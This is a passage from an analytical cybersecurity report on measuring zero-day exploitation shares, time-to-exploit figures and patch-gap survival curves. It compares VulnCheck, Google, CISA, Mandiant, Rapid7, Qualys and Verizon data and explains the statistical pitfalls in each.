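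Finally, the two lists rely on different evidence. In VulnCheck's list, 118 sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw. Google uses its own research and public reports that it considers reliable, though it can't independently confirm all of them. Both lists miss attacks that nobody noticed. Google thinks its count of 14 zero-days in edge devices is too low, because most such devices can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers.

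Google counted 90 zero-days, so at least 166 of VulnCheck's 256 early exploits are not on its list. The published figures don't show how many of those came after a patch, how many affected products that Google doesn't follow closely, or how many had weaker evidence. If a single number is needed, the better list is the one whose test fits the question. Google's test is better for judging whether patching would have helped, but its list has no matching count of known vulnerabilities, so it can't give the share of exploited vulnerabilities that were zero-days. Dividing Google's 90 by VulnCheck's 884 gives 10%, but this isn't a valid share because the two counts cover different populations.

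Google's total counts each unpatched flaw separately, and an attack on a modern phone often needs several flaws in sequence. Charrier and colleagues say that combinations of three or more flaws contributed to the rise in mobile zero-days from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Better phone security can therefore raise the zero-day count without any increase in attacks.

Neither series shows a steady trend. Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. VulnCheck's share was 23.6% in 2024 and 28.96% in 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 23.43% of 495 vulnerabilities for the first half of 2026. That is about 116 early exploits, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025, so the count fell proportionally less than the share. The mix of products also changed. Content management systems accounted for 18% of VulnCheck's new entries in 2025 and a third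 in the first half of 2026. With the list changing this much, a five-point change in the share is weak evidence that attackers' behavior changed.

### What the CISA catalog leaves out

Many analyses start from the CISA KEV catalog because it is free, official and conservative. The catalog lists a vulnerability only if it has a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, and each condition excludes some exploited vulnerabilities. The silently fixed SonicWall flaw has no CVE. CISA cannot verify attacks that only the victim knows about. A flaw with no available remedy can stay out of the catalog while attackers use it.

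In 2025 CISA added 245 vulnerabilities from 99 vendors to its catalog, while VulnCheck added 884 from 518 vendors. Garrity notes that most of CISA's additions are serious flaws in products that are common across the US government. That is expected, since federal agencies have to fix the flaws in the catalog. A flaw in a WordPress plugin for small shops may meet the conditions and still get little attention.

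VulnCheck's decoys provide a more direct check. In the first half of 2026 they recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalog. The other 49 include two flaws in LangFlow, a program for building AI applications. According to Garrity, attackers used them to break in, collect passwords and install cryptocurrency-mining software. VulnCheck sells a competing service, so it has a reason to draw attention to CISA's gaps. But CISA counts even failed attempts as exploitation, so the attacks on VulnCheck's decoys should count.

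CISA can act quickly in prominent cases. It added CVE-2025-53770 to its catalog the day after Microsoft's warning, as The Record reported, but that was still 13 days after the first attempts against the related flaws. To calculate the catalog's zero-day share, an analyst has to look up each entry's patch date and earliest reported attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a dated patch for only 16% of their exploited vulnerabilities, so many entries would remain unknown. The entries with complete dates would probably come mostly from large vendors that publish orderly advisories, and their zero-day share could be quite different from the whole catalog's.

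### Where zero-days dominate

*Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) finds that 56.4% of 2025's ransomware vulnerabilities were discovered through zero-day exploitation. Ransomware causes much of the near-term damage that AI assessors worry about, so this is a serious reason to test whether AI can discover new vulnerabilities.

The 56.4% figure covers only new vulnerabilities that appeared in known ransomware incidents in 2025. Condon says there were only a small number of these, but her summary doesn't give the count. The figure could come from as few as 39 vulnerabilities (22 of 39), in which case reclassifying three would move the share by almost eight points. It also excludes the older vulnerabilities that ransomware groups keep using. The set is likely to grow, because investigators often connect a vulnerability with ransomware long after the first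 reports of exploitation.

The 56.4% also doesn't mean that ransomware groups found the flaws or were the first to exploit them. A spy agency can use a zero-day for months until somebody notices and the vendor releases a patch, and a ransomware group can then build an exploit from the patch. That flaw would count towards the 56.4% even if every ransomware victim had failed to install the patch. Charrier and colleagues know of only two zero-days from 2025 that attackers reportedly used in operations ending in ransomware. They may have missed some, but if 22 or more ransomware vulnerabilities began as zero-days, other attackers probably exploited many of them first.

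The share of vulnerabilities first exploited as zero-days is even higher in the lists of most exploited vulnerabilities that the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI publish with partner agencies abroad. CISA's *2023 Top Routinely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that attackers first exploited most of the year's top vulnerabilities as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022. NSA's press release (2024) puts the number at 11 of 15, or 73%. NSA's announcement of the 2022 list (2023) had stressed known vulnerabilities and unpatched systems.

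The 2023 finding covers only how exploitation of each of the 15 vulnerabilities began. The agencies chose them because attackers exploited them frequently, but frequent exploitation can come almost entirely after the patch. In the invented case, the flaw would count as one of the 11 even though 90% of its victims could have patched. Zero-days may also be more likely to get onto such a list, because a flaw that attackers are already using gets publicity, which attracts other attackers.

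Mandiant's cases show the same pattern. The three vulnerabilities its investigators encountered most often in 2025, in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and SharePoint, were all zero-days. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the patch in April, and six more did afterwards. The early groups were therefore 40% of the total, the same share as for SharePoint. Both shares rest on minimum counts of the groups that one company could tell apart, so the match is probably a coincidence.

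### No dataset counts victims

No public dataset appears to divide a broad sample of recent intrusions into those that used a zero-day and those that used a known vulnerability. Bilge and Dumitras came closest by counting attacked computers, but their study is more than a decade old and covers few zero-days. The breach reports count victims but don't separate the two kinds of exploit. The catalogs make that separation only roughly, and they don't include victim counts.

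The zero-day share by victim is not always low, so it would be wrong to assume a low share where data is missing. In the Oracle campaign of 2025, a criminal group began breaking into customers' systems no later than 9 August, weeks before a patch was available, and started sending extortion emails at the end of September. A group that plans a single large theft has good reason to reach as many victims as it can before anyone notices. In a campaign like that, most victims are hit before a patch exists, and prompt patching would have saved few of them.

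Mandiant's figures can be used to estimate a rough minimum for the zero-day share of its own exploit cases. Investigators found GOLDVEIN.JAVA, a malicious program from the Oracle campaign, in 3.2% of the company's 2025 investigations. Exploits began 32% of the investigations with an identified vector, a restriction stated in the full edition of Kutscher's report but not in his summary. Cases traced to an exploit therefore make up at most 32% of all Mandiant's investigations. If the intruders got in before the patch in every GOLDVEIN.JAVA case, zero-day exploitation in this campaign alone accounts for at least a tenth of the intrusions that Mandiant traced to an exploit. Early victims of the SAP and SharePoint flaws would add to that share.

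The estimate has weak points. Kutscher says only that the successful attacks of August "may constitute" exploitation of the Oracle zero-day, and some customers may have called Mandiant about break-ins that happened after the patch. Mandiant's clients also include many large organizations and espionage targets, which are more likely than a small clinic to be attacked with a zero-day. A zero-day share of 10% or more, counted by victim, is plausible for Mandiant's clients. The share could be much lower for the small businesses in Verizon's data, and no published figure gives an upper limit for either group.

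## How to measure the time from disclosure to exploitation

Catalogs of exploited vulnerabilities don't count victims, but they do contain dates, which help show how long customers had to patch before attacks began. The usual measure is the time to exploit:

*time to exploit = date of first known exploitation − starting date*

Analysts measure the time to exploitation from either the day the patch came out or the day the CVE record appeared. A negative result means attacks began before that day. Published averages for 2025 range from minus 7 days to 120 days, mostly because analysts count different things.

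### Five answers for one flaw

For the invented flaw in Tarnbrook's gateway, the choice of dates gives anything from 8 to 21 days.

| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 14 April | First attack, 28 April | 14 |
| CVE record, 16 April | First attack, 28 April | 12 |
| Patch, 14 April | Catalog listing, 5 May | 21 |
| CVE record, 16 April | Catalog listing, 5 May | 19 |
| CVE record, 16 April | Public exploit code, 24 April | 8 |

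Only the rows that end on 28 April measure the time to exploit. Those that end on 5 May also include the week that passed before a catalog listed the flaw. The 8-day count ends when exploit code was published, not when an attack occurred. Older studies often used that end point because exploit code is easy to date. Unit 42's *State of exploit development*, for instance, found that exploit code came out an average of 37 days after the patch.

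As in classifying zero-days, the patch date is a better starting point than the CVE date, but CVE dates are easier to collect. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found that vulnerabilities took about two weeks on average to appear in the NVD, the US government database built on CVE records. If the count starts from an NVD date two weeks late, an attack ten days after disclosure appears to have happened four days before disclosure. An extreme case in Jericho's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) is CVE-1999-0145, which covers a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983.

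Analysts also have to decide which vulnerabilities to count. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* argues for leaving out CVEs from earlier years, because they reflect how secure software used to be. That is reasonable for judging today's software, but it excludes every flaw that attackers took years to start exploiting.

### Ten vulnerabilities with a mean of minus seven

Suppose attackers first exploit ten vulnerabilities at −90, −40, −5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 14 and 30 days from the patch's release. The mean is −7 days, even though attackers first exploit seven of the ten after the patch. The median is 2.5 days. The table shows how different choices change both averages.

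| Vulnerabilities included | Mean (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | −7 | 2.5 |
| Without the earliest and the latest | −1.25 | 2.5 |
| Without the three zero-days | 9.3 | 5 |
| All ten, plus one first exploited after three years | 93.2 | 3 |

Adding one old flaw to the list moves the mean by 100 days but hardly changes the median. The mean is just as sensitive to long zero-day campaigns. If investigators had missed the first 70 days of the longest campaign, they would have recorded −20 days instead of −90, and the mean would have been zero. More thorough investigation can therefore push the mean below zero even if attackers have not become faster.

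### Mandiant, VulnCheck and Rapid7

Mandiant measures the time to exploitation from the patch's release and reports a mean that includes zero-days. Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* gives Mandiant's earlier figures, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives the 2023 figure. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025.

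| Period | Mandiant's mean time to exploit (days) |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

VulnCheck reports the median time from a CVE's publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation. Garrity puts it at 120 days for 2025 and 80 days for the first half of 2026, with old CVEs included.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) gives the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing in the CISA catalog as 8.5 days for 2024 and 5.0 days for 2025. Each median covers only vulnerabilities that became public that year, had a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, and were later listed by CISA. Rapid7's announcement (2026) puts these medians under a heading about the time "from disclosure to exploitation", although neither uses the date of an attack.

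These figures can all be correct. If attackers use a zero-day for 90 days before its patch and CVE record appear, and CISA lists it a day after they appear, Mandiant and VulnCheck count the delay as −90 days, while Rapid7 counts it as 1 day. A flaw published in 2019 that attackers first exploit in 2025 adds a delay of about six years to VulnCheck's sample but doesn't enter Rapid7's.

Even similar figures can measure different things. Tenable's *Quantifying the Attacker's First-Mover Advantage* reported a median of −7.3 days for vulnerabilities from late 2017, almost the same as Mandiant's figure for 2025. But Tenable's figure is the difference between the time until exploit code was available (5.5 days) and the time defenders took to check for the flaw (12.8 days).

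### Why VulnCheck's median fell

The fall from 120 to 80 days suggests that attackers became a third faster. Garrity's counts by length of delay give a different picture.

| Delay after CVE publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (exploited by publication day, or no published record) | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
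| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share exploited within 31 days was 38% in 2025 and 39% in the first half of 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly listed flaws were more than a year old. Another 49 old flaws in 2026 would have restored their share to 36% and probably returned the median to around its 2025 level. One organization searching its archives for old attacks could supply that many.

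The Rapid7 median also depends on how fast CISA lists a flaw. If CISA had listed Tarnbrook's flaw two days after the first attack instead of seven, the delay would have dropped from 19 days to 14 with no change in the attack.

### Why Mandiant's mean fell

Part of the apparent acceleration in Mandiant's series may come from changes in the sample. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, analyzed 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant, including old flaws that attackers first exploited in those years, such as CVE-2010-1871. Mandiant's later samples, for 2021–22 and for 2023, contain only vulnerabilities disclosed in those years. One nine-year delay adds about 55 days to a mean over 60 vulnerabilities. Such cases could therefore account for most of the 63 days, but Metrick and colleagues don't report a mean, so it's unclear whether that figure includes them.

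The share of zero-days in the sample also rose, from 58% in 2018–19 to 70% in 2023. Suppose every zero-day attack begins 20 days before the patch and every attack on a known vulnerability begins 20 days after it. The rise in the zero-day share would then lower the mean from about −3 days to −8, even if no attacker had become faster at building exploits from patches.

For assessing AI, the speed of attacks that follow a patch matters more than the overall mean time to exploit, because those are the attacks that faster exploit building would speed up. Metrick and colleagues' figures imply that, among vulnerabilities first exploited after the patch, attackers exploited about 29% within a week and 64% within a month. *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (Gerlach, 2026) quotes later Google figures of 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These percentages match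 12 and 23 of the 41 such vulnerabilities in the 2023 sample.

By this measure, attacks on newly patched flaws were no faster in 2023 than in 2018–19, even though the mean fell from 63 days to 5. The samples are small (about 25 and 41 vulnerabilities), so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. They also don't cover the years since 2023, when the mean turned negative.

### Is patching pointless if the mean is negative?

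Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* cites the figure of −7 days and concludes that the race to patch faster than attackers has hit "a hard mathematical ceiling". Kutscher takes the same figure to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That is true of many vulnerabilities, but a negative mean doesn't show that it is true of most. The ten vulnerabilities above have the same mean as Mandiant's estimate, yet patching them quickly would have made a large difference. A customer who installed each patch on the day of its release would have been ahead of the first attack in seven of the ten cases, one who waited a week in three, and one who waited five weeks in none.

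The sign of the mean time to exploitation doesn't show whether attackers exploited most vulnerabilities before or after a patch. In 2023 Mandiant's mean was still positive, at 5 days, although attackers had exploited 70% of the vulnerabilities before a patch.

The time to exploit is also measured only to the first attack anywhere, so it leaves out later attackers whom a patch can still stop, such as those who joined the SharePoint attacks. Metrick and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a North Korean group exploited a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player for months before the flaw became public. A Russian group began using it within eight days of disclosure, and others followed within about a month.

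Qualys' own data leave substantial room for patching to help. Of 52 prominent vulnerabilities with complete exploitation timelines, only half had a working exploit in attackers' hands before public disclosure. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) warns that exploitation is outpacing patches, but still recommends "rapid patching" of internet-facing systems. The negative mean does support the narrower conclusion that patching alone cannot protect the first victims of a zero-day, so organizations also need ways to detect and contain intruders.

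### Delays that haven't happened yet

A vulnerability published three weeks ago can't yet have a time to exploit of six months. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that observation ends before some of the events have occurred. It makes attackers appear to exploit recent vulnerabilities faster than older ones.

Suppose attackers never change their speed. Every year five flaws become public on 1 January, and the first attacks follow after 5, 30, 200, 500 and 900 days. An analyst who counts on 30 June 2026 gets these results:

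| Published on 1 January | Delays visible so far (days) | Mean (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5, 30, 200, 500, 900 | 327 |
| 2025 | 5, 30, 200, 500 | 184 |
| 2026 | 5, 30 | 17.5 |

The mean falls by 95% in two years although nothing has changed.

Censoring may affect Rapid7's comparison in the same way. If its 2024 figures include flaws that CISA listed in 2025 or later, the 2024 flaws had a year longer to be listed than the 2025 ones. Rapid7's mean fell from 61.0 days in 2024 to 28.5 in 2025. If the 2024 sample consists of the 71 exploited flaws that Rapid7 counts for that year, removing five with delays of 500 days would lower its mean to about 28 days. The median would change much less, so its fall from 8.5 to 5.0 days is harder to explain this way.

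Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time to exploit, shows the most dramatic drop. According to Gerlach, its mean fell from 2.3 years for 2018 to minus 23 hours for 2026. Gerlach concedes that the 2026 figure leaves out slow cases. Such an omission can make an average negative, though Gerlach argues that it can't. For example, the ten vulnerabilities have a mean of −7 days when counted 60 days after their patches. If an eleventh, patched at the same time, is first attacked on day 100, the mean rises to 2.7 days. Gerlach also argues that the site's mean can be negative only if most cases are, because the site trims extreme values from both ends before averaging. But trimming the ten vulnerabilities leaves a mean of −1.25 days, even though six of the remaining eight were exploited after the patch.

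The series overstates delays for the early years, while for recent years it can't yet include long ones. Jericho, who works on a competing vulnerability database, points out that hardly anyone kept lists of exploited vulnerabilities in 2018. VulnCheck, one of the site's sources, dates only from 2021. If the only date for a 2018 flaw is the day a later catalog listed it, the recorded delay is at least two years, even if attackers used the flaw in its first week. Jericho also found that the site defines the delay in two ways, one ending when exploitation is confirmed and the other when an exploit becomes available. Attackers may well have become faster since 2018, but we can't tell from this series by how much.

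### Attacks that come to light late

If a flaw is already listed as exploited, new evidence of an old attack can only move the date of its first known exploitation earlier, which makes the time to exploit shorter or more negative. Such evidence can also add a flaw that nobody knew attackers had used, and its delay may be years.

Google's yearly counts of zero-days have risen slightly after first publication. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) counted 97 for 2023. Scoop's *Enterprise Security In The Crosshairs* (2025) raised that to 98, and Charrier and colleagues (2026) raised it to 100. The count for 2024 rose from 75 to 78 in one year. Revisions of a few percent would hardly affect a count of zero-days, but a handful of newly found long campaigns could easily move the mean time from disclosure to exploitation by several days.

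Many dates are also vague. CPO Magazine reports that some of the attacks behind Mandiant's 2023 figure are dated only to a month or quarter. If an analyst assigns them all to the first day of that period, the mean will be too low. The change from −1 to −7 days between 2024 and 2025 is small enough that the treatment of vague dates matters.

### Vulnerabilities that nobody is known to have exploited

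Every series above includes only vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, so Rapid7's median of 5.0 days doesn't show how likely a new serious flaw is to be attacked within a week. Rapid7 counted just over 18,100 vulnerabilities with a severity score of 7 or more in 2025 and confirmed exploitation of 146 of them, or 0.8%. Even among 2023 vulnerabilities with public exploit code, Mandiant knew of no exploitation for 72%.

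Some of those flaws may have been attacked without anyone noticing. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, warned about a similar problem in predicting exploits, where the label "not exploitable" can be wrong. Still, someone planning for a new flaw needs to know both how likely an attack is and how soon it would come, and the time to exploit measures only how soon.

A better design starts with all the vulnerabilities published in a period and follows them forward. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* did this for CVEs published in 2019, which it tracked through the first half of 2020. To compare two such groups fairly, an analyst gives each vulnerability the same number of days:

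*share exploited within t days = CVEs exploited within t days of publication ÷ all CVEs published in the period*

Only CVEs at least *t* days old should count. Delays longer than *t* days then can't distort the comparison between old and new vulnerabilities, because the analyst ignores them for both.

### The 31-day check

Garrity's counts of vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of CVE publication come close to this design. He gives 196 for 2024, 194 for 2025 and roughly 200 for the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure must cover only half a year, because VulnCheck's full-year data for 2025 contain 336 such vulnerabilities. That fits Garrity's grouping of CVEs by half-year of publication, though he doesn't say which half of 2024 or 2025 he used. Reading the 2024 and 2025 figures as full-year totals would wrongly suggest that early exploitation had doubled.

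On that reading, the number of early exploits has barely changed. Their share of all published CVEs has fallen because the number of CVEs grew by 45% in six months. VulnCheck's ratio of 1.4 newly exploited vulnerabilities per 100 new CVEs implies about 35,000 CVEs in the first half of 2026, and about 0.6% of these were exploited within 31 days. If the 194 early exploits belong to the second half of 2025, the share then was about 0.8%. The count is the more reliable measure, because a rise in minor CVEs can lower the share without reducing the risk to anyone.

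The 2026 count is slightly incomplete if the data end on 30 June, because CVEs published in June hadn't yet had their full 31 days. At the rate of the earlier months, only about six cases would be missing for this reason. Evidence that surfaces later could add more cases.

Attacks can speed up within the 31 days even if the total stays steady. VulnCheck recorded 80 vulnerabilities exploited between 1 and 31 days after publication in all of 2025, or about 40 per half-year, and 75 in the first half of 2026. Exploitation on or before publication day fell slightly. The near-doubling after publication is the strongest sign of acceleration in these data, and it occurred in the period when attackers can work from a published flaw.

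The 35 extra cases may still come from what VulnCheck records, because it added about 80 more entries for content management systems than in an average half of 2025, more than twice the number of extra cases. Garrity could test this by repeating the count without content management systems. Until someone does, the 31-day figures are evidence against a general surge in early exploitation, but they don't show whether attackers have become quicker to exploit newly published flaws.

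## How to measure the patch gap and what it gives an attacker

Having an exploit ready a week earlier helps an attacker most if few machines have the patch by then. To estimate the benefit, an analyst needs a survival curve, which gives the share of vulnerability instances still unpatched after each number of days:

*share open after t days = instances still unpatched after t days ÷ all instances at the start*

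In patch scanner data, roughly two-thirds of instances of vulnerabilities in the CISA catalog are still unpatched after a week, and roughly a third after four weeks.

### Ten machines and seven patches

Suppose a flaw affects ten machines. Their owner patches seven of them, on days 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 30, and the other three are still unpatched when the records end on day 60. The median patching time for the seven is 6 days, but six of the ten machines are still unpatched at the end of day 6. A median that leaves out unpatched machines makes patching look faster than it is, and it can even fall if the owner gives up on the slowest machines. The survival curve includes all ten machines, with 60% unpatched on day 7, 40% on day 28 and 30% on day 60.

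Machines with short records need special treatment. Suppose the owner bought two of the three unpatched machines only ten days before the records end, so we can't know whether they will have the patch by their thirtieth day. Counting them as open puts the share of machines open on day 30 at 30%. The standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, counts them only for the ten days on record. Five of the ten machines are open on day 10, and three of those remain under observation. One of the three gets the patch on day 15, so the estimate falls from 50% to 33%. One of the remaining two gets it on day 30, and the estimate falls to 17%.

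### A billion scanner records

The survival curve in Verizon's 2026 DBIR uses more than a billion records from Qualys, whose software scans customers' machines for known flaws. The two companies' reports are therefore not independent evidence about how quickly flaws are fixed. The table gives the percentage of instances of these flaws still open, using figures from the appendix to Qualys' report. Each year runs from November to October, so 2025 began in November 2024.

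| Days after CISA listed the flaw | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 68.1 |
| 28 | 44.6 | 34.8 | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| 91 | 32.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 20.6 |
| 182 | 25.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| 364 | 18.0 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Total instances (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |

Patching improved until 2024 and then fell back to about its 2023 level. The 9% still open at the end of the 2025 curve is about 47 million instances. Verizon attributes the setback mainly to the number of instances, which grew almost eightfold in three years while the number of organizations changed little.

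Volume is a plausible cause, but the number of instances is a poor measure of work, since one automatic browser update can close thousands of them and patching a single gateway may take a whole weekend. Verizon found that the median organization had 16 cataloged vulnerabilities to patch in 2025, up 45% from 11, while the number of instances rose by 78%.

Qualys argues that defenders did not slow down, citing a median time from detection to closure that stayed at 9 days and an average that fell from 32.0 to 23.6 days. Both figures leave out instances that are still open, and slow closures have had the least time to appear in the newest year's data. If the 47.1 million open instances all closed after 200 days, the 2025 average would rise from 23.6 to about 39 days. Qualys sells software that automates patching, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that manual patching has reached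 its limit.

The long tail for 2025 may also look worse than it is. Qualys counts 47.3 million instances open at day 364 and 47.1 million still open when observation ended. In the 2024 data, the count fell from 15.1 million to 10.7 million because owners had time to close more of them after day 364. The near match for 2025 suggests that Qualys treats a flaw listed in, say, September 2025 as open at day 364 if it was open when the records stopped. That would be the same mistake as counting the two new machines as open on day 30. Qualys warns that short observation affects the tail, but says it makes the tail look better. The problem affects the figures for days 7 and 28 much less.

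The main part of Qualys' report has another curve, which shows 11.9% of instances open at 90 days rather than 20.6% at 91. It probably covers only instances that were eventually closed. Removing the open instances from the appendix's 2025 data gives 12.8%, which is close to 11.9%. Anyone quoting a survival curve should check that it includes instances that are still open.

### When the clock starts

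Verizon's curve starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalog, as Abbasi, writing for Qualys, states in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, although Verizon in one place describes the curve as showing what organizations fix "in the first week after detection". Verizon says that 60% to 70% of instances are still open at day 7. Qualys' yearly figures fit that range more closely when counted from the listing (60.0% to 70.7%) than when counted from detection (58.3% to 63.5%).

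Neither measurement starts when the patch is released, so neither gives the full patch gap. The clinic in the Tarnbrook example installed the patch 49 days after its release and 28 days after the catalog listing, so the curve based on listings would understate the clinic's gap by three weeks.

The share of instances still open also starts below 100%, because some owners patch before CISA lists a flaw and Qualys counts those instances as closed on day 0. In 2025, 452.4 million of the 527.3 million instances, or 86%, were open on day 0.

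How much patching appears to have slowed in 2025 depends on where the count starts. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of instances still open at day 7 rose by 8.1 points when counted from CISA's listing of the flaw, but by only 1.9 points when counted from its detection by a scanner. Much of the difference arises because only 12.1% of instances already had the patch when CISA listed the flaw, down from 16.6%. If CISA now lists flaws sooner after disclosure, as Rapid7's medians suggest, owners have less time to patch before the listing, and the share still open afterward rises even if nobody patches more slowly.

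The stable first-week result doesn't establish a "speed of light" for patching, as Verizon suggests it might. The curve averages over all kinds of machines and owners, so it could stay nearly flat even if the best organizations could go faster. In 2025, owners patched 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaws.

### Nine days and 43 days

Verizon also reports a median of 43 days for fully patching a cataloged vulnerability, up from 32 the year before. Both this count and Qualys' 9 days start at detection, but Qualys measures how long it takes to patch one machine, while Verizon measures how long a company takes to patch every affected machine. A company that patches half of its laptops by day 9 and a forgotten server on day 43 is consistent with both figures.

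The two medians also weight companies differently. A company with 100,000 machines dominates Qualys' count of instances, but Verizon takes a median within each company and then weights every company equally. Verizon's company figures come from more than 13,000 organizations and several scanning firms, so the samples differ too.

Companies fully patched only 26% of the cataloged vulnerabilities that scanners found on their networks in 2025, down from 38%. They left 16% entirely unpatched, up from 12%, so they had patched the remaining 58% on only some machines. The 43-day median can cover only the cases in which companies finished patching. The median for all cases is unknown because fewer than half were complete at the end of the year. Some of the unfinished cases involved flaws that had only recently been added to the catalog.

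The 26% is compatible with Qualys' finding that owners closed 91% of instances. If a company has 14 affected machines and each independently has a 91% chance of being patched, the company will patch all 14 only 27% of the time (0.91¹⁴ ≈ 0.27). The share of instances is the right figure for estimating how many machines an attacker could reach, while the share of companies is better for estimating how many companies still have at least one way in.

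### What a week's head start gives an attacker

The survival curve makes it possible to calculate what an attacker gains from an earlier exploit. Take 100 instances that are all open on the day the patch comes out, and suppose 65 are still open on day 7 and 35 on day 28. One unpatched instance that stays open for one day is one instance-day. If the number of open instances falls in a straight line between those dates, the exposure is:

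*days 0 to 7: (100 + 65) ÷ 2 × 7 = 577.5 instance-days*

*days 7 to 28: (65 + 35) ÷ 2 × 21 = 1,050 instance-days*

In the first four weeks, an attacker whose exploit is ready on day 7 has 1,050 instance-days in which to use it, while one whose exploit is ready on day 0 has 1,627.5, or 55% more. That difference is the benefit of building an exploit a week faster, with or without AI, if several assumptions hold.

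The calculation starts at the patch's release, but its percentages come from a curve that starts at CISA's listing. No published curve that starts at the patch date covers the same machines. Using Qualys' exact 2025 figures from the listing onwards (86%, 68.1% and 35.0%) lowers the gain to about 50%, so the rounding and the starting share make little difference here.

The calculation also assumes that defenders don't react, but earlier attacks would probably lead to an earlier warning. If the warning cut the open share to 50% on day 7 and 25% on day 28, the early attacker would have 1,312.5 instance-days, and the gain over the late attacker would shrink from 55% to 25%.

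The four-week limit has a larger effect. Over 364 days, Qualys' 2025 figures give about 540 instance-days in the first week and about 6,400 from day 7 on. A week's head start therefore adds about 8% to the exposure an attacker can use over a year. More than three-quarters of the year's exposure comes after day 28, when even a slow attacker has had time to build an exploit.

Instance-days are a suitable measure of opportunity for an attacker who works through targets slowly. For an attacker who can hit every vulnerable instance on the internet in one day, the gain from starting earlier is the number of extra instances reached. A sweep on day 0 reaches 100 instances and a sweep on day 7 reaches 65, so the early sweep reaches 54% more. This advantage doesn't shrink over a longer period, because the late attacker can no longer reach the 35 instances patched in the first week.

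All these figures treat every instance as equally easy to reach from the internet, which is wrong. According to Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026), most high-risk instances are on endpoints, such as laptops, that are not critical to the business. An outsider usually can't connect to a laptop directly and has to get its user to open a file or visit a website. Owners also patch endpoints quickly. In Qualys' study of 52 prominent vulnerabilities, the median time to close endpoint flaws was consistently under 14 days, compared with 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs on many routers and switches.

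For machines like those routers, the curve is much flatter. Suppose 95 of 100 are open on day 7 and 85 on day 28. The early attacker then has about 2,570 instance-days and the late attacker 1,890, a gain of 36%. For a one-day sweep, the gain is only 5%. Slowly patched devices give attackers more total exposure, but speed helps less because most of them will still be open a week later. Speed helps most against owners who patch in the first few days.

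According to Qualys, for example, attackers first exploited a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic, a program that runs business applications, 71 days after disclosure, and the median time to patch it was 125 days. More than half of the machines that owners eventually patched were therefore still vulnerable when the attacks began. An exploit on day 1 would have reached at most about twice as many of those machines.

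When attackers exploit a flaw before it is disclosed, every affected machine is exposed. Attackers used Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool, for 30 days before it became public. Qualys estimates that the average affected organization had about 400 vulnerable machines during that time, or 12,000 instance-days of exposure. That is almost twice the 6,200 or so added in the 23 days after disclosure. The rest of the year added about 14,600. But these figures measure opportunities for attack, and only attackers who knew of the flaw could use the ones before disclosure.

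Attackers keep using old flaws. Verizon found that attackers had recently exploited 991 vulnerabilities in the CISA catalog. It classed nearly half of these as "persistent", and they were attacked on an average of 96% of days. Only a fifth of the persistent group had CVE identifiers from 2024 or 2025. Machines that remain unpatched long after a fix is released are therefore in danger if attackers can reach them.

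The curve may not describe breached organizations well, because it covers only machines that somebody scans. An organization that pays for a scanner probably patches faster than one that doesn't, and even a careful organization may have machines it never scans. Both problems suggest that the open share among victims is higher than Qualys' average.

### Would faster updates have stopped state-linked groups?

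The exposure calculation assumes that attackers arrive at a steady rate. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) uses the dates of real attacks instead. Its dataset, compiled from more than 500 public reports, covers 352 campaigns from 2008 to early 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient hacking groups that often work for governments. Of these campaigns, 162 exploited at least one vulnerability, and 119 of those (73%) exploited only vulnerabilities whose CVE was already public.

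They then tested imaginary companies with different update policies against the campaigns that exploited any of five programs: Microsoft Office 2016, Adobe's Flash Player, Acrobat Reader and Air, and the Java runtime. Judging by the percentages, there were 72 such campaigns. They counted a campaign as a potential success if the company had a vulnerable version installed at any time after the campaign began.

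| Update policy | Updates installed | Campaigns that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every release, immediately | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every release, after 1 month | 357 | 58–64% |
| Every release, after 3 months | 350 | 72–75% |
| Every release, after 7 months | 337 | 86–88% |
| After a CVE appears, with 1 month's delay | 44 | 61–67% |
| After a CVE appears, with 3 months' delay | 44 | 74–76% |
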